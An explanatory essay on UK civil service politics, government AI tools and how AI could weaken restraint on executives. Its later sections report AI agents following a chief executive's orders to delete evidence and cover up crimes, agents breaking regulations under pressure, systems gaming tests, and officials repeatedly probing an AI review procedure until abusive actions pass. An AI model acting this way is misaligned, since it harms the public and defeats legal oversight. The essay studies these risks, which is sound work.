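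Yong also gives a democratic reason for keeping officials impartial. Parties that lose an election have a reason to keep taking part in democratic politics if they know they can use the same permanent civil service when they win. If Reform UK filled the top posts with its own supporters, the next government would have good reason to replace them with its own, much as each party now appoints more peers in response to the other.

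In the Institute for Government's *Danny Kruger will only fix the centre of government*, Keenan and Thomas accept much of Kruger's criticism of Whitehall and welcome his plans to break up the Cabinet Office and reduce turnover. But they think he has mistaken weakness for conspiracy, because power is scattered between departments and no all-powerful cabinet secretary is blocking ministers. They warn that letting political appointees remove officials at will would deprive the government of expertise, discourage frank advice and increase the risk of corruption.

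Political appointments can work in other countries. Keenan acknowledges in *Reform UK’s reported civil service purge plan would be a big mistake* that the German government chooses its top two tiers of officials politically. But the German system developed over two centuries, whereas press reports in March 2026 suggested that Reform UK would dismiss the same two tiers in Britain. Keenan doubts that greater belief in a government's programme would fix poor management or a lack of outside experience. She also thinks that officials would stop giving unwelcome advice if they saw that promotion depended on believing in the programme.

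Kruger says his party would assess its appointees rigorously on merit. Thomas, in *Danny Kruger and Antonia Romeo have more in common than they think*, objects that Farage and his colleagues would decide what counts as merit, which would favour friends of friends. Kruger has not yet given a good answer. An independent panel could check that candidates were competent and still let ministers choose among them, but that would be close to the present system.

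The unions were more hostile. Prospect, which represents specialists such as scientists, said the plans would take a "wrecking ball" to the service and produce "Reform yes men". PCS, the largest civil service union, had pledged to "embolden members to challenge Reform", and voted to double its reserves so it could pay for industrial action under a Reform UK government. Such statements are Kruger's best evidence of resistance, though a union's campaign does not show how officials behave at work. Keenan and Thomas say that any official who would not serve an elected government should lose their job.

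### The Institute's proposed civil service act

The Institute for Government would also change the law, but to give the service firmer foundations. In 2024 the Institute called for a new statute and a board to hold the service's leaders to account for reform, and in 2025 it published a draft bill. According to Yong, the bill states that the civil service "exists as part of the state" and that its main function is to serve the governments of the UK, Scotland and Wales. The service would also have a duty to remain capable of doing this, which the Institute calls stewardship. The Civil Service Commission and the three parliaments would oversee it.

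Stewardship would give officials a legal reason to object if, for example, a minister wanted to drive out a department's experts, but it would not entitle them to refuse a lawful policy. The UK Governance Project, whose members included Helen MacNamara, proposed in 2024 that the law should also forbid ministers from directing officials to act against the Civil Service Code. At present only the Ministerial Code contains such a rule, and the prime minister can rewrite it.

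Yong sees advantages in making Parliament the source of officials' wider duties, because officials would no longer have to rely on a vague loyalty to the Crown. But they would have to be much more open with Parliament about where their obedience to ministers ends, which they have traditionally preferred to leave unclear. Ministers and the opposition politicians who expect to replace them also have little reason to limit ministers' control.

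Romeo is reviewing the organisation and performance of the civil service and aims to report early in 2027, according to Civil Service World's *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings in early 2027* (2026). Thomas considers the review the best chance of improvement in years. Even if the review led to a new Act, a later majority could repeal it, just as Kruger proposes to repeal the existing one. New Zealand put a duty of stewardship into law in 2020. In 2025 its government introduced a bill to amend that law, arguing that the duty distracted officials from supporting the government in power.

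## UK plans to automate civil service work

Ministers need officials partly because much of government consists of reading, writing and processing cases. Since 2025 British ministers have planned to hand some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly large language models, which produce text in response to instructions. The plans they have announced go far beyond the tools officials have built, and there is little good evidence yet on how much those tools save.

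### The March 2025 rule and the £45 billion

Keir Starmer's cabinet took up the idea in November 2024, according to *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* report (Dunn, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told ministers that language models could take over much of officials' administrative work. Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, recalled that ministers had spent two months finding out how hard their jobs were and saw AI as "the way out of this problem". Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Starmer, had been more cautious months earlier, saying that the government would only find out whether the savings existed by "ripping up" parts of the state and rebuilding them.

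In March 2025, Starmer announced a general rule that nobody should spend "substantive time" on a task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard" (Horton 2025, *Keir Starmer presses home AI plans for government*). The announcement was timed to coincide with a speech that Pinsent Masons' *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’* dates to 13 March. The rule leaves open who decides whether the tool's work is good enough. Heart's *'Almost certain' civil service staff numbers will be cut* reports that a minister described staff cuts at the time as "almost certain".

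Starmer also spoke of savings of up to £45 billion. That figure comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, which ministers published in January 2025. It is an estimate of what the country could gain each year from "full potential digitisation" of public services, and equals 4–7% of public sector spending. It therefore covers hospitals, councils and much else besides the civil service. DSIT (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides it into three parts, which add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding:

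- £36 billion from simplifying and automating the delivery of services
- £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels
- £6 billion from reducing fraud and error

Most of the £45 billion depends on automating what a DSIT minister called routine tasks, according to Dunton (2025) in *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. TechRadar's *UK PM says AI should soon replace civil servants* reported that Starmer's figure covered savings from digital tools and reforms before the government had introduced any AI, not savings from AI. Politicians and journalists have often failed to distinguish the two, and Dunn quotes Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, calling AI itself a "£45bn jackpot".

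The figure also mixes money with time. If AI saves an official an hour, the Treasury gains nothing unless the department cuts staff or the official uses the hour for work the government would otherwise have paid for. A speaker quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce, "We've done the £45bn". The House of Commons science and technology committee called the estimate "minister-led hype", according to Wirebyte's *UK parliament committee criticizes government's £45 billion digital savings*.

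### The Humphrey tools

The government has its own team of AI engineers, the Incubator for AI. In January 2025 it launched a set of tools called Humphrey, after the wily senior official in the television comedy *Yes, Minister*. Four of them were for officials who work on policy and legislation:

- **Consult** sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes, which analysts would otherwise do by hand.
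- **Redbox** summarised policy papers and drafted briefings and emails.
- **Parlex** searches parliamentary debates, questions and committee evidence. Officials who manage a bill can use it to work out which MPs are likely to object and why.
- **Lex** searches Acts, regulations and court judgments, and answers legal questions in plain English with references to the original text.

Two of the four have since lost much of their official backing. The Incubator retired Redbox in 2025, after more than 6,000 people had used it. By then, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, Microsoft was including similar tools in packages the government had already bought. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that the Department for Business and Trade had been adapting its own copy for two years for use with sensitive material, and kept it under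 the name DBT Assist. DSIT then closed its Parlex pilot, though other parts of government still use the tool, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, officials have used Consult on 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027 if further tests go well.

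Civil Service World's *Summer 2026* (2026) describes three other tools that do narrower jobs outside policy work. Justice Transcribe writes up probation officers' meetings with offenders. Whitemail scans letters to the Department for Work and Pensions for signs that the writer may be at risk of harm. Extract turns old planning maps and documents into data that council staff can search.

The table shows how far each tool goes towards making a decision, and who is in a position to catch its mistakes.

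| Tool | What it produces | Role of the AI | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Themes in consultation responses | Advises | Analysts |
| Redbox, DBT Assist, Microsoft Copilot | Summaries, briefings, emails | Drafts | The official using it |
| Parlex | Relevant statements by MPs and peers | Advises | The official using it |
| Lex | Answers about the law | Advises | The official, by following the references |
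| Justice Transcribe | Notes of a meeting | Drafts | The probation officer who was there |
| Whitemail | Alerts about particular letters | Advises | Staff who read the letter |
| Extract | Planning data | Prepares records | Council planning staff |

None of these tools makes decisions about people or policy. The Home Office went further with an older form of automation, which checked the residence of more than six million people when EU citizens applied to stay in Britain after it left the EU. The 2025 review presented this as an example to follow.

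For most of the tools, the main check is the official using the tool, whose time it is supposed to save. How well this works depends on the task. A probation officer remembers the meeting and will probably notice an error in the notes. An official who reads only the themes Consult has found will not notice an unusual argument filed under the wrong one, unless someone checks the original responses. A senior official who runs AI programmes, whom Civil Service World gives the pseudonym David Black, says campaigners can now use AI to produce consultation responses in bulk. An analyst could then receive an accurate summary of the responses that reflects opinions few people hold.

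The government also does not control the AI models these tools use. A freedom of information request showed that Consult, Lex and Parlex were built on models from the American company OpenAI, according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*. Dunn argues that Britain is handing political power to foreign companies whose models may reflect their owners' views. Jack Perschke, who founded a British AI company, asks in Civil Service World whether a department could replace its model if the price rose sharply or relations with the United States changed. He has an interest in the answer, because he wants departments to buy the kind of shared system that would let them switch, but the risk is real for any department that has cut the staff who used to do the work.

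### What the trials measured

The largest trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. From September to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations used it, according to UK Parliament (2025). They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a normal working day. DSIT acknowledges that the figure comes from participants' own estimates. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, or leave out the time they spend correcting the assistant's output.

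The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate trial of Copilot with 1,000 licences in the last three months of 2024. Its evaluators asked users how much time they had saved and also compared some users' work with that of colleagues who did not have the tool. Users wrote faster but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

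These results are compatible. Officials may well have finished emails and summaries sooner without the department getting more done, since neither trial tracked what most of them did with the time they saved. The department's trial is the better guide to productivity because it looked at finished work, though it was much smaller. Both trials tested the AI of late 2024, and models have since become far better at the kind of data analysis that Copilot did badly.

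More recent surveys suggest that most officials have not yet seen large benefits. An average saving of 26 minutes a day would be more than two hours a week, but only about a quarter of officials in the latest Civil Service People Survey said AI was saving them more than one hour a week, according to Civil Service World. Some of the others may not have had access to Copilot, or may do jobs it cannot help with. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, gives the example of a work coach who has to see jobseekers in person all day. Even so, 71% of officials expected AI to change their job significantly within five years.

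The FDA union surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers in 2025. Nearly two-thirds had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration, such as organising meetings. Only 29% of civil servants said anyone had consulted them about AI at work. One recalled that senior staff had first told everyone not to use it and never clearly explained when that changed.

The narrower tools have more convincing results. Probation officers used Justice Transcribe for more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. That is believable because the tool replaces one task that takes a known amount of time. The Incubator's own evaluations found that Consult sorted responses about as well as human analysts did. But even a perfect tool can save only what the work costs now. Neowin estimates that Consult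 could save at most £20 million in staff costs, which is less than a twentieth of one per cent of £45 billion. To get near £45 billion, the government would have to automate much larger areas of work, such as benefit claims, tax returns and hospital administration.

### The 2026 roadmap and the pressure to cut staff

In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, published a roadmap for digital government. Much of it concerns websites, data and old computer systems. A new unit is to redesign up to four major public services by March 2028, using AI to help handle enquiries and individual cases. By October 2028 the Treasury is due to see departments' spending and performance data almost as soon as they record it, which would help it challenge their plans.

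Progress has been slower than the government's language suggests. Kalbir Sohi, the government's first chief AI officer, told a conference in 2026 that there was "a bit of a chasm between our ambition and where we are". He also said that much of the official AI handbook, then little more than a year old, was already out of date.

Old computer systems are a large part of the problem. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, described a pilot that worked well in testing but could not go live because the data it needed was spread over several systems, and no one could say what would break if the department changed them. DSIT now calls replacing such systems "our most urgent task". When it closed its Parlex and Redbox pilots, it also moved staff away from writing guidance on the ethics of data and AI. But it kept the rule that departments must publish records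 of the algorithms they use, which gives outsiders at least one way to find out what departments use AI for.

The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, required them to cut administration costs by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30 and allocated about £2 billion to AI. If the tools save less than ministers hope, departments will still have to make the cuts, by stopping some work or doing it less carefully.

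Staff at the Department for Business and Trade have already faced an "AI-enabled" restructure. Civil Service World's July article *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) warns against change "by stealth" and argues that staff should be involved in reform rather than have it imposed on them. The department's evaluators had found no gain in productivity from Copilot. Newer models may have given the department good reason to change its mind, but it would need to repeat its trial to show that.

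Dunlop notes that in the summer of 2026 the civil service still had no strategic workforce plan, so managers did not know which skills to keep, build up or let AI replace. A department that cuts jobs before planning could lose the staff who know a subject well enough to spot AI's mistakes. Reform UK also wants heavy job cuts, but Labour began the drive to automate, which would probably continue under either party.

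Antonia Romeo's review of the civil service, due early in 2027, could fill this gap. *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (Hill 2026) reports that Romeo added leading AI adoption to her published objectives at the start of November 2026. In her annual lecture on 10 November, she said that the future civil service "must look very different" but should keep the values in its Code.

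Jess Sargeant, who attended the lecture for the think tank Demos, welcomed Romeo's interest in "using AI to make public services more human". But she thought Romeo would have to go beyond the solutions in the lecture, and wanted a clearer answer to what the future civil service is for, according to Demos' *Cabinet Secretary’s lecture on the future civil service* (2026). The answer also matters for automation, because AI can replace much of a service that exists only to carry out ministers' wishes quickly. If officials are also supposed to give ministers honest and independent advice, the government needs to decide which officials it must keep.

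### AI in an Act of Parliament and the Spending Review

Dunn reports two uses of AI that are closer to the centre of power than any of the Humphrey tools. The first is in legislation. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to write laws with AI. British officials working on AI in government shared the story with amusement, because an Act of Parliament already contained text from a language model. One of them told Dunn that they "were tempted to say: 'We got there first,'" but they decided to keep it quiet.

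Dunn does not name the official or the Act, or say how much of the text came from the model or who revised it. Most of the people he interviewed asked to remain anonymous. The claim is plausible, since many officials were using such tools by then, but outsiders cannot check it. If it is true, government lawyers could still have corrected the AI's wording, ministers had to approve the bill, and both Houses had to pass it. But MPs and peers who did not know where the passage came from had no particular reason to give it extra scrutiny.

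Case saw no problem with the practice and asked why anyone would resist a technology that could "save vast amounts of time". Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, answers that "writing is thinking", and that a court case decades later may depend on one word of an Act. The dispute over the 2023 protest regulations supports her, because the Court of Appeal decided it largely on the meanings of "serious" and "minor". But people wrote those regulations with no reported help from AI and still got them wrong. The danger in using AI is that a drafter may accept a fluent sentence without working out how a court would interpret it.

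Parliament is a weaker check if its members use the same tools. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, told Dunn that he had sat through three hours of speeches full of ChatGPT's stock phrases. One was "I rise to speak", which is how members of the US Congress begin speeches.

Dunn also reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, but does not say who told him. He concludes that foreign software now "helps decide" how much Britain spends on schools, hospitals and housing, which goes further than his evidence. Analysing a bid is a form of advice, and ministers still had to agree the budgets. But advice can have a great deal of influence when a few people have to judge hundreds of proposals quickly. A model that scored the bids or picked out which to cut would have had much more influence than one that only summarised them, and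 Dunn does not say which it did. The Treasury could clear this up by publishing its instructions to the software and explaining how its officials checked the answers.

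## How AI could remove human restraint inside government

The AI tools British officials use now leave decisions to people. If later systems make and carry out decisions themselves, ministers will depend on fewer officials, which would make officials less able to restrain them. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, some of which would require only a modest extension of current technology, while others would require AI to have replaced most human work.

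### Refusal, leaks, speed, attribution and dependence

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 research agenda on the United States by a group of legal scholars, describes four of these mechanisms. The scholars disagree about how much AI a government should use, but they all expect AI to strengthen the executive unless lawmakers take precautions.

AI could remove human restraint most directly by replacing officials who might refuse unlawful orders. American officials may refuse such an order because they find it wrong or fear that a later administration will prosecute them, and the law protects them from punishment at work for refusing. An AI system has no career to lose and cannot be imprisoned. Some scholars expect developers to optimise such systems for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. AI removes this restraint only if it can do an official's whole task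 and has not been designed to refuse. If a person still has to approve each step, that person can object, but approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the records behind it, as Niu (2026) points out in *The Chancellor Trap*.

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) compares US civil servants to ballast, because there are so many of them and they stay when presidents leave. Replacing tens of thousands of people is slow and easy to notice. But if a department ran on AI, a new leader could make a welfare programme favour one group over another by changing one instruction. This would work only if the leader controlled the instructions centrally and nobody else had to approve the change.

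AI could also reduce leaks. The public learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and about secret government surveillance because insiders such as Edward Snowden spoke up. Developers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to use it for their most controversial work. This argument assumes that few people can see what the system is doing. If many employees can read its records, any of them can leak them, and the records would be better evidence than one person's memory.

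Niu offers some indirect evidence about exposure. From 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suggests that these governments deal with failures internally, before they become a political issue. But these governments may simply have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents cannot separate the two explanations.

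A government using AI might act on thousands of cases before a court could hear the first one. Judges could still award compensation afterwards, but that is a poor remedy for someone wrongly deported. The danger is greatest when an action is hard to reverse and the law lets it take effect immediately. A compulsory waiting period would remove much of the advantage of acting faster than the courts.

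It may also be hard to prove that the government was responsible. The scholars imagine an AI agent hacking a rival politician without revealing whom it works for. This problem arises mainly with covert operations, because a tax demand or visa refusal has to carry the department's name to have any effect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from officials to the whole population. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, do useful work and serve in the army, which has given even selfish rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse to suppress a protest. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every state in that position by generating most of its revenue and doing the work of its officials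 and security forces. Competition between states and the wish to save money both encourage this, so it could happen without anyone planning it.

This last argument is the most speculative of the five because it depends on AI replacing most human labour. That change would also have the widest effects. A government would still need people's votes on election day, but it would need their cooperation much less between elections.

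### Peterson's model of an inherited procedure

Restraint could weaken even if the AI follows every rule. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen. A government cannot safely use AI for official decisions unless someone can check the results against the law, so it builds a review procedure. The model divides possible government actions into those that are clearly permitted, those that are clearly forbidden, and contested ones, whose legality is open to argument. Britain's 2023 protest regulations were contested until the courts quashed them.

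The review procedure either lets an action go ahead or flags it for delay, revision or rejection. Peterson calls the boundary between the two results the "alignment surface". A later government inherits the procedure. If that government wants to weaken democracy, it can propose a contested action, see whether the procedure flags it, and revise it until it passes.

Peterson gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In an ordinary bureaucracy, the leader has to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them may refuse or leak. With AI-based review, the leader's staff can keep rewriting their justification until it passes and then reuse it in other cases.

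Suppose that p̄ is the highest acceptable probability that such a government finds at least one damaging action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter. The probability stays at or below that level as long as

μ₀(r) + N(x) · ν(s; r) ≤ −ln(1 − p̄)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the scale of the system, or the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and N(x) is the number of decision points this creates.
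- s is codification, or how standardised and repeatable the review is.
- r stands for the safeguards against misuse.
- μ₀(r) measures the vulnerability that would exist without the standardised system.
- ν(s; r) measures the vulnerability that each decision point adds.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The value of ν depends on how often the government can try. If it can make M attempts at each decision point, and each has probability q of passing review and doing lasting damage, then ν = −M ln(1 − q). The table uses illustrative numbers, with q = 0.001 and μ₀ = 0.

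| Decision points (N) | Attempts at each (M) | Left side of the condition | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.25 | 22% |

If p̄ is 50%, the right side is 0.69, so only the second system exceeds the limit. A tiny chance of success on each attempt becomes a large one over many attempts, because the government needs to succeed only once. The third row shows the effect of limiting attempts, one of the safeguards Peterson recommends. He also wants to separate the people who review actions from those who carry them out, and to let courts and other bodies reverse abuses quickly.

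The model's most surprising result is that reforms meant to improve auditing can raise the risk. Auditing alone never does so in the model, because better records make open lawbreaking easier to catch. But reforms that make decisions easier to audit often standardise the criteria for approving them too. A tactic that passes once is then more likely to pass again elsewhere. Peterson writes the total probability that democracy fails under such a government as

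F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ)

where F₀ is the probability that open lawbreaking succeeds and μ is the left side of the earlier condition. More codification lowers F₀ but raises μ. In a simplified version of the model, further codification increases the total risk when

(1 − F₀)ηx > −∂F₀/∂s

Here ηx is the rate at which codification adds to μ, and the right side is the rate at which codification still reduces open lawbreaking. The first records and rules prevent a lot of blatant abuse, so they are worth having. Later ones prevent less but still make the procedure easier to learn.

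Precise rules can also settle questions that used to be contested, which leaves a bad government less room to exploit. Peterson accepts that if codification does this fast enough, the reversal disappears. He assumes the shapes of the curves in his model and does not estimate any of these quantities from a real government. He does make testable predictions. For example, after a change of government, contested actions should clear review more often where AI handles many decisions and insiders get quick feedback. The effect should be weaker where AI only advises.

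Peterson also shows how a government with good intentions could create the danger. Under pressure to save money, the government expands the system faster than it can build safeguards. A later government only partly reverses the expansion because public services have come to depend on it. Britain's AI plans are accompanied by cuts to departments' administration budgets, which create this kind of pressure.

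### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The best-documented case of automation overriding officials' objections is Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reported income was correct. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for money.

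Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without a job. Averaged over the year, this came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme inferred undeclared income in every fortnight for which the person had truthfully reported none. The method worked properly only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have.

The government had expected to make 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion. Instead it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Counts of everyone affected range from at least 430,000 (The Canberra Times) to more than 500,000 (the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In 2020 the government agreed to repay the money with A$112 million in interest (The Conversation). In June 2026 a court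 approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives.

Officials had warned about the scheme from the beginning. The Department of Human Services designed it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. The table lists some of the objections collected in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

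| Date | Official | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | David Mason, Social Services | The method was "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment |
| January 2015 | Andrew Whitecross, Social Services | His department did not support a plan that was inaccurate and probably unlawful |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, Human Services compliance officer | Staff were being asked to "commit a fraudulent act" |
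| July 2017 | Tyson Fawcett, tax office | Human Services should stop using the tax data until it explained how it was using them |

Social Services also had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Other officials got round these warnings by deceiving their colleagues. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, falsely told Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law.

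In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, misled the investigation, even though she had raised concerns about averaging in 2015. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's top lawyers, advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove an overpayment.

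A Royal Commission, or public inquiry, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there was in whether the scheme was legal, and how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the legal problem. The Ombudsman, the tribunal that heard appeals and two other oversight bodies did almost nothing to hinder the scheme.

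Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but cleared the other four. Those cleared included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. Holmes had found that Morrison knew of a warning that averaging conflicted with the law. The commission decided that he had relied on his department's later paperwork for the proposal, which was one of 51, and accepted his evidence that he had never asked officials to avoid new legislation. It also cleared Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. A separate inquiry had found that Campbell breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times, partly by failing to seek legal advice, according to The New Daily (2024).

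### What Robodebt can show about AI

Robodebt's software did simple arithmetic. Anton van den Hengel, an AI professor quoted in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), said no AI was involved, only "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". The case therefore cannot show whether a modern language model would obey an unlawful order. A model that had read the legislation might have spotted the error, but Mason spotted it in 2014, before the scheme began, and the scheme still went ahead.

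The case is better evidence of what happens when a department removes people from routine decisions. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes as writing that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. An official who looks at a person's file can notice that they were out of work when they claimed benefits. The automated scheme left recipients to prove this themselves, sometimes years later. A single mistake in its design therefore affected hundreds of thousands of people.

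It is harder to argue that human officials restrained the government. Robodebt ran for more than four years despite their warnings, and some senior officials used their positions to protect it. In *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, Johnson (2023) describes how frontline staff told the Royal Commission that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal. This resembles the capitulation that Yong forecasts for Britain.

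The objectors did leave a written record, which investigators later used to show what the departments had known. If AI had replaced Mason and Taylor, that evidence might not exist. Replacing officials with AI would therefore remove some restraint, but less than the claim that a professional civil service guards the constitution implies.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and giving a public body the power to audit them. It also wanted departments to give frontline staff better ways to report problems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

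### Building AI to refuse unlawful instructions

AI could also restrain a government better than people do, because a system can log every step, including drafts that officials would rather not keep. In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a manager at Social Services, drafted an email saying that current law did not support the Robodebt proposal, but the wording was later softened. A complete log would preserve both versions and show who made the change.

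Automated decisions may also be more accurate and consistent, as Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes. A claimant's result would not depend on which official handled the file. But consistency helps only if the rule is lawful, and Robodebt consistently applied an unlawful rule. AIhub (2023) argues that the harm would never have occurred if the designers had built the system to uphold the law.

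Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars turned this idea into a general proposal, "law-following AI", in 2025. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal borrows from the law on human agents, such as employees. An employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders is still responsible, which makes it harder for employers to profit from crimes by delegating them. If AI agents had no similar duty to obey the law, a minister could escape this restraint by replacing officials with them.

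Current models do not reliably behave this way. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a company's chief executive told its AI agents to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Each model went through the scenario ten times, and the table gives some of the results.

| Model | Runs in which it followed the illegal instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 10 |
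| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 |
| Grok-4 | 5 of 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 10 of 10 |

Ordinary workplace pressure can also produce violations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as chatbots that helped a company's employees buy goods and services. Demands from managers, financial incentives and pressure from employees each led to large failures to follow regulations. Putting the rule in the model's standing instructions was not enough to prevent these failures. Stating the penalty could make compliance worse, because some models then weighed the fine against the benefits of breaking the rule. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents broke EU law while carrying out harmless requests, and found that current training methods do not make them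 as reliable as the law requires.

These experiments used companies rather than governments, and most of the models in the cover-up test date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The experiments also did not test human employees in the same scenarios, and people often comply too, as Robodebt showed. But the models differed enough to show that obedience is not inevitable in AI. It depends on how developers train a model and which model an organisation chooses. Okamoto and colleagues therefore call choosing a model "a governance decision", and a government that wanted no resistance could choose an obedient model.

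Passing a test may not show that an AI system will obey the law, either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that researchers can make an AI system treat the law as a duty instead of an obstacle, because such systems often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose. A system that avoids only detectable violations could pass the test and still break the law when nobody can detect it.

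A legislature could make refusal compulsory instead of leaving the decision to the department that buys the system. The Lawfare article suggests studying whether government AI could automatically comply with court orders and report abuses to legislators. It also warns that the American government has tried to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse, so a developer's promise to keep them may not last without legal protection.

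Even a reliable system would need a rule for how certain the law must be before it refuses an instruction. An AI that followed the British civil service's standard and refused only what is clearly unlawful might have rejected Robodebt, but it would carry out the contested actions in Peterson's model and anything a new Act made lawful. If it refused whenever the law was in doubt, it would block many legitimate policies, and the company that trained it would gain a power over elected ministers that no civil servant has.

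## Whether democracies with few veto points are more exposed

In any country, AI could free ministers from officials who object. Britain or New Zealand arguably has more to fear from this than the United States, because officials provide a larger share of the restraint where few other people can legally block a government. Replacing them with AI would then remove more of the total restraint.

### The argument as a calculation

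Let a be the probability that officials fail to stop an abusive order, and v the probability that every other check then also fails. The order succeeds only if both happen, so its probability of success is a × v. If AI raises a by Δa and changes nothing else, that probability rises by v × Δa. Since v is higher in a country with few vetoes, the same loss of official restraint raises the probability of success more there.

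The table uses invented numbers to show how much this depends on the assumptions. The other checks fail with probability 0.8 in the country with few vetoes and 0.4 in the country with many. AI raises the probability that officials fail from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Assumption | Few vetoes | Many vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes only a | 40% to 72% (+32 points) | 20% to 36% (+16 points) |
| Same, but officials in the low-veto country already failed 80% of the time | 64% to 72% (+8 points) | 20% to 36% (+16 points) |
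| AI also raises v, to 0.9 and 0.7 | 40% to 81% (+41 points) | 20% to 63% (+43 points) |

If officials in the low-veto country were already obedient, that country is more dangerous with or without AI, but AI adds less to the danger. If judges and legislators relied on officials to reveal abuses, AI weakens those checks too. The country with many vetoes then loses slightly more protection, because it had more to begin with.

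### How much restraint officials provide now

An essay in Prospect magazine argues that Britain is especially vulnerable. America's federal structure provides "political fire doors" against the central government, whereas the limits on a British government with a firm majority are only "practical and conventional".

Britain has few formal vetoes, and its officials do not necessarily make up for the lack of them. They must help carry out orders that may be unlawful but are not clearly so, and Yong expects them to give way to a determined government. In Australia, officials' warnings did not stop the Robodebt scheme.

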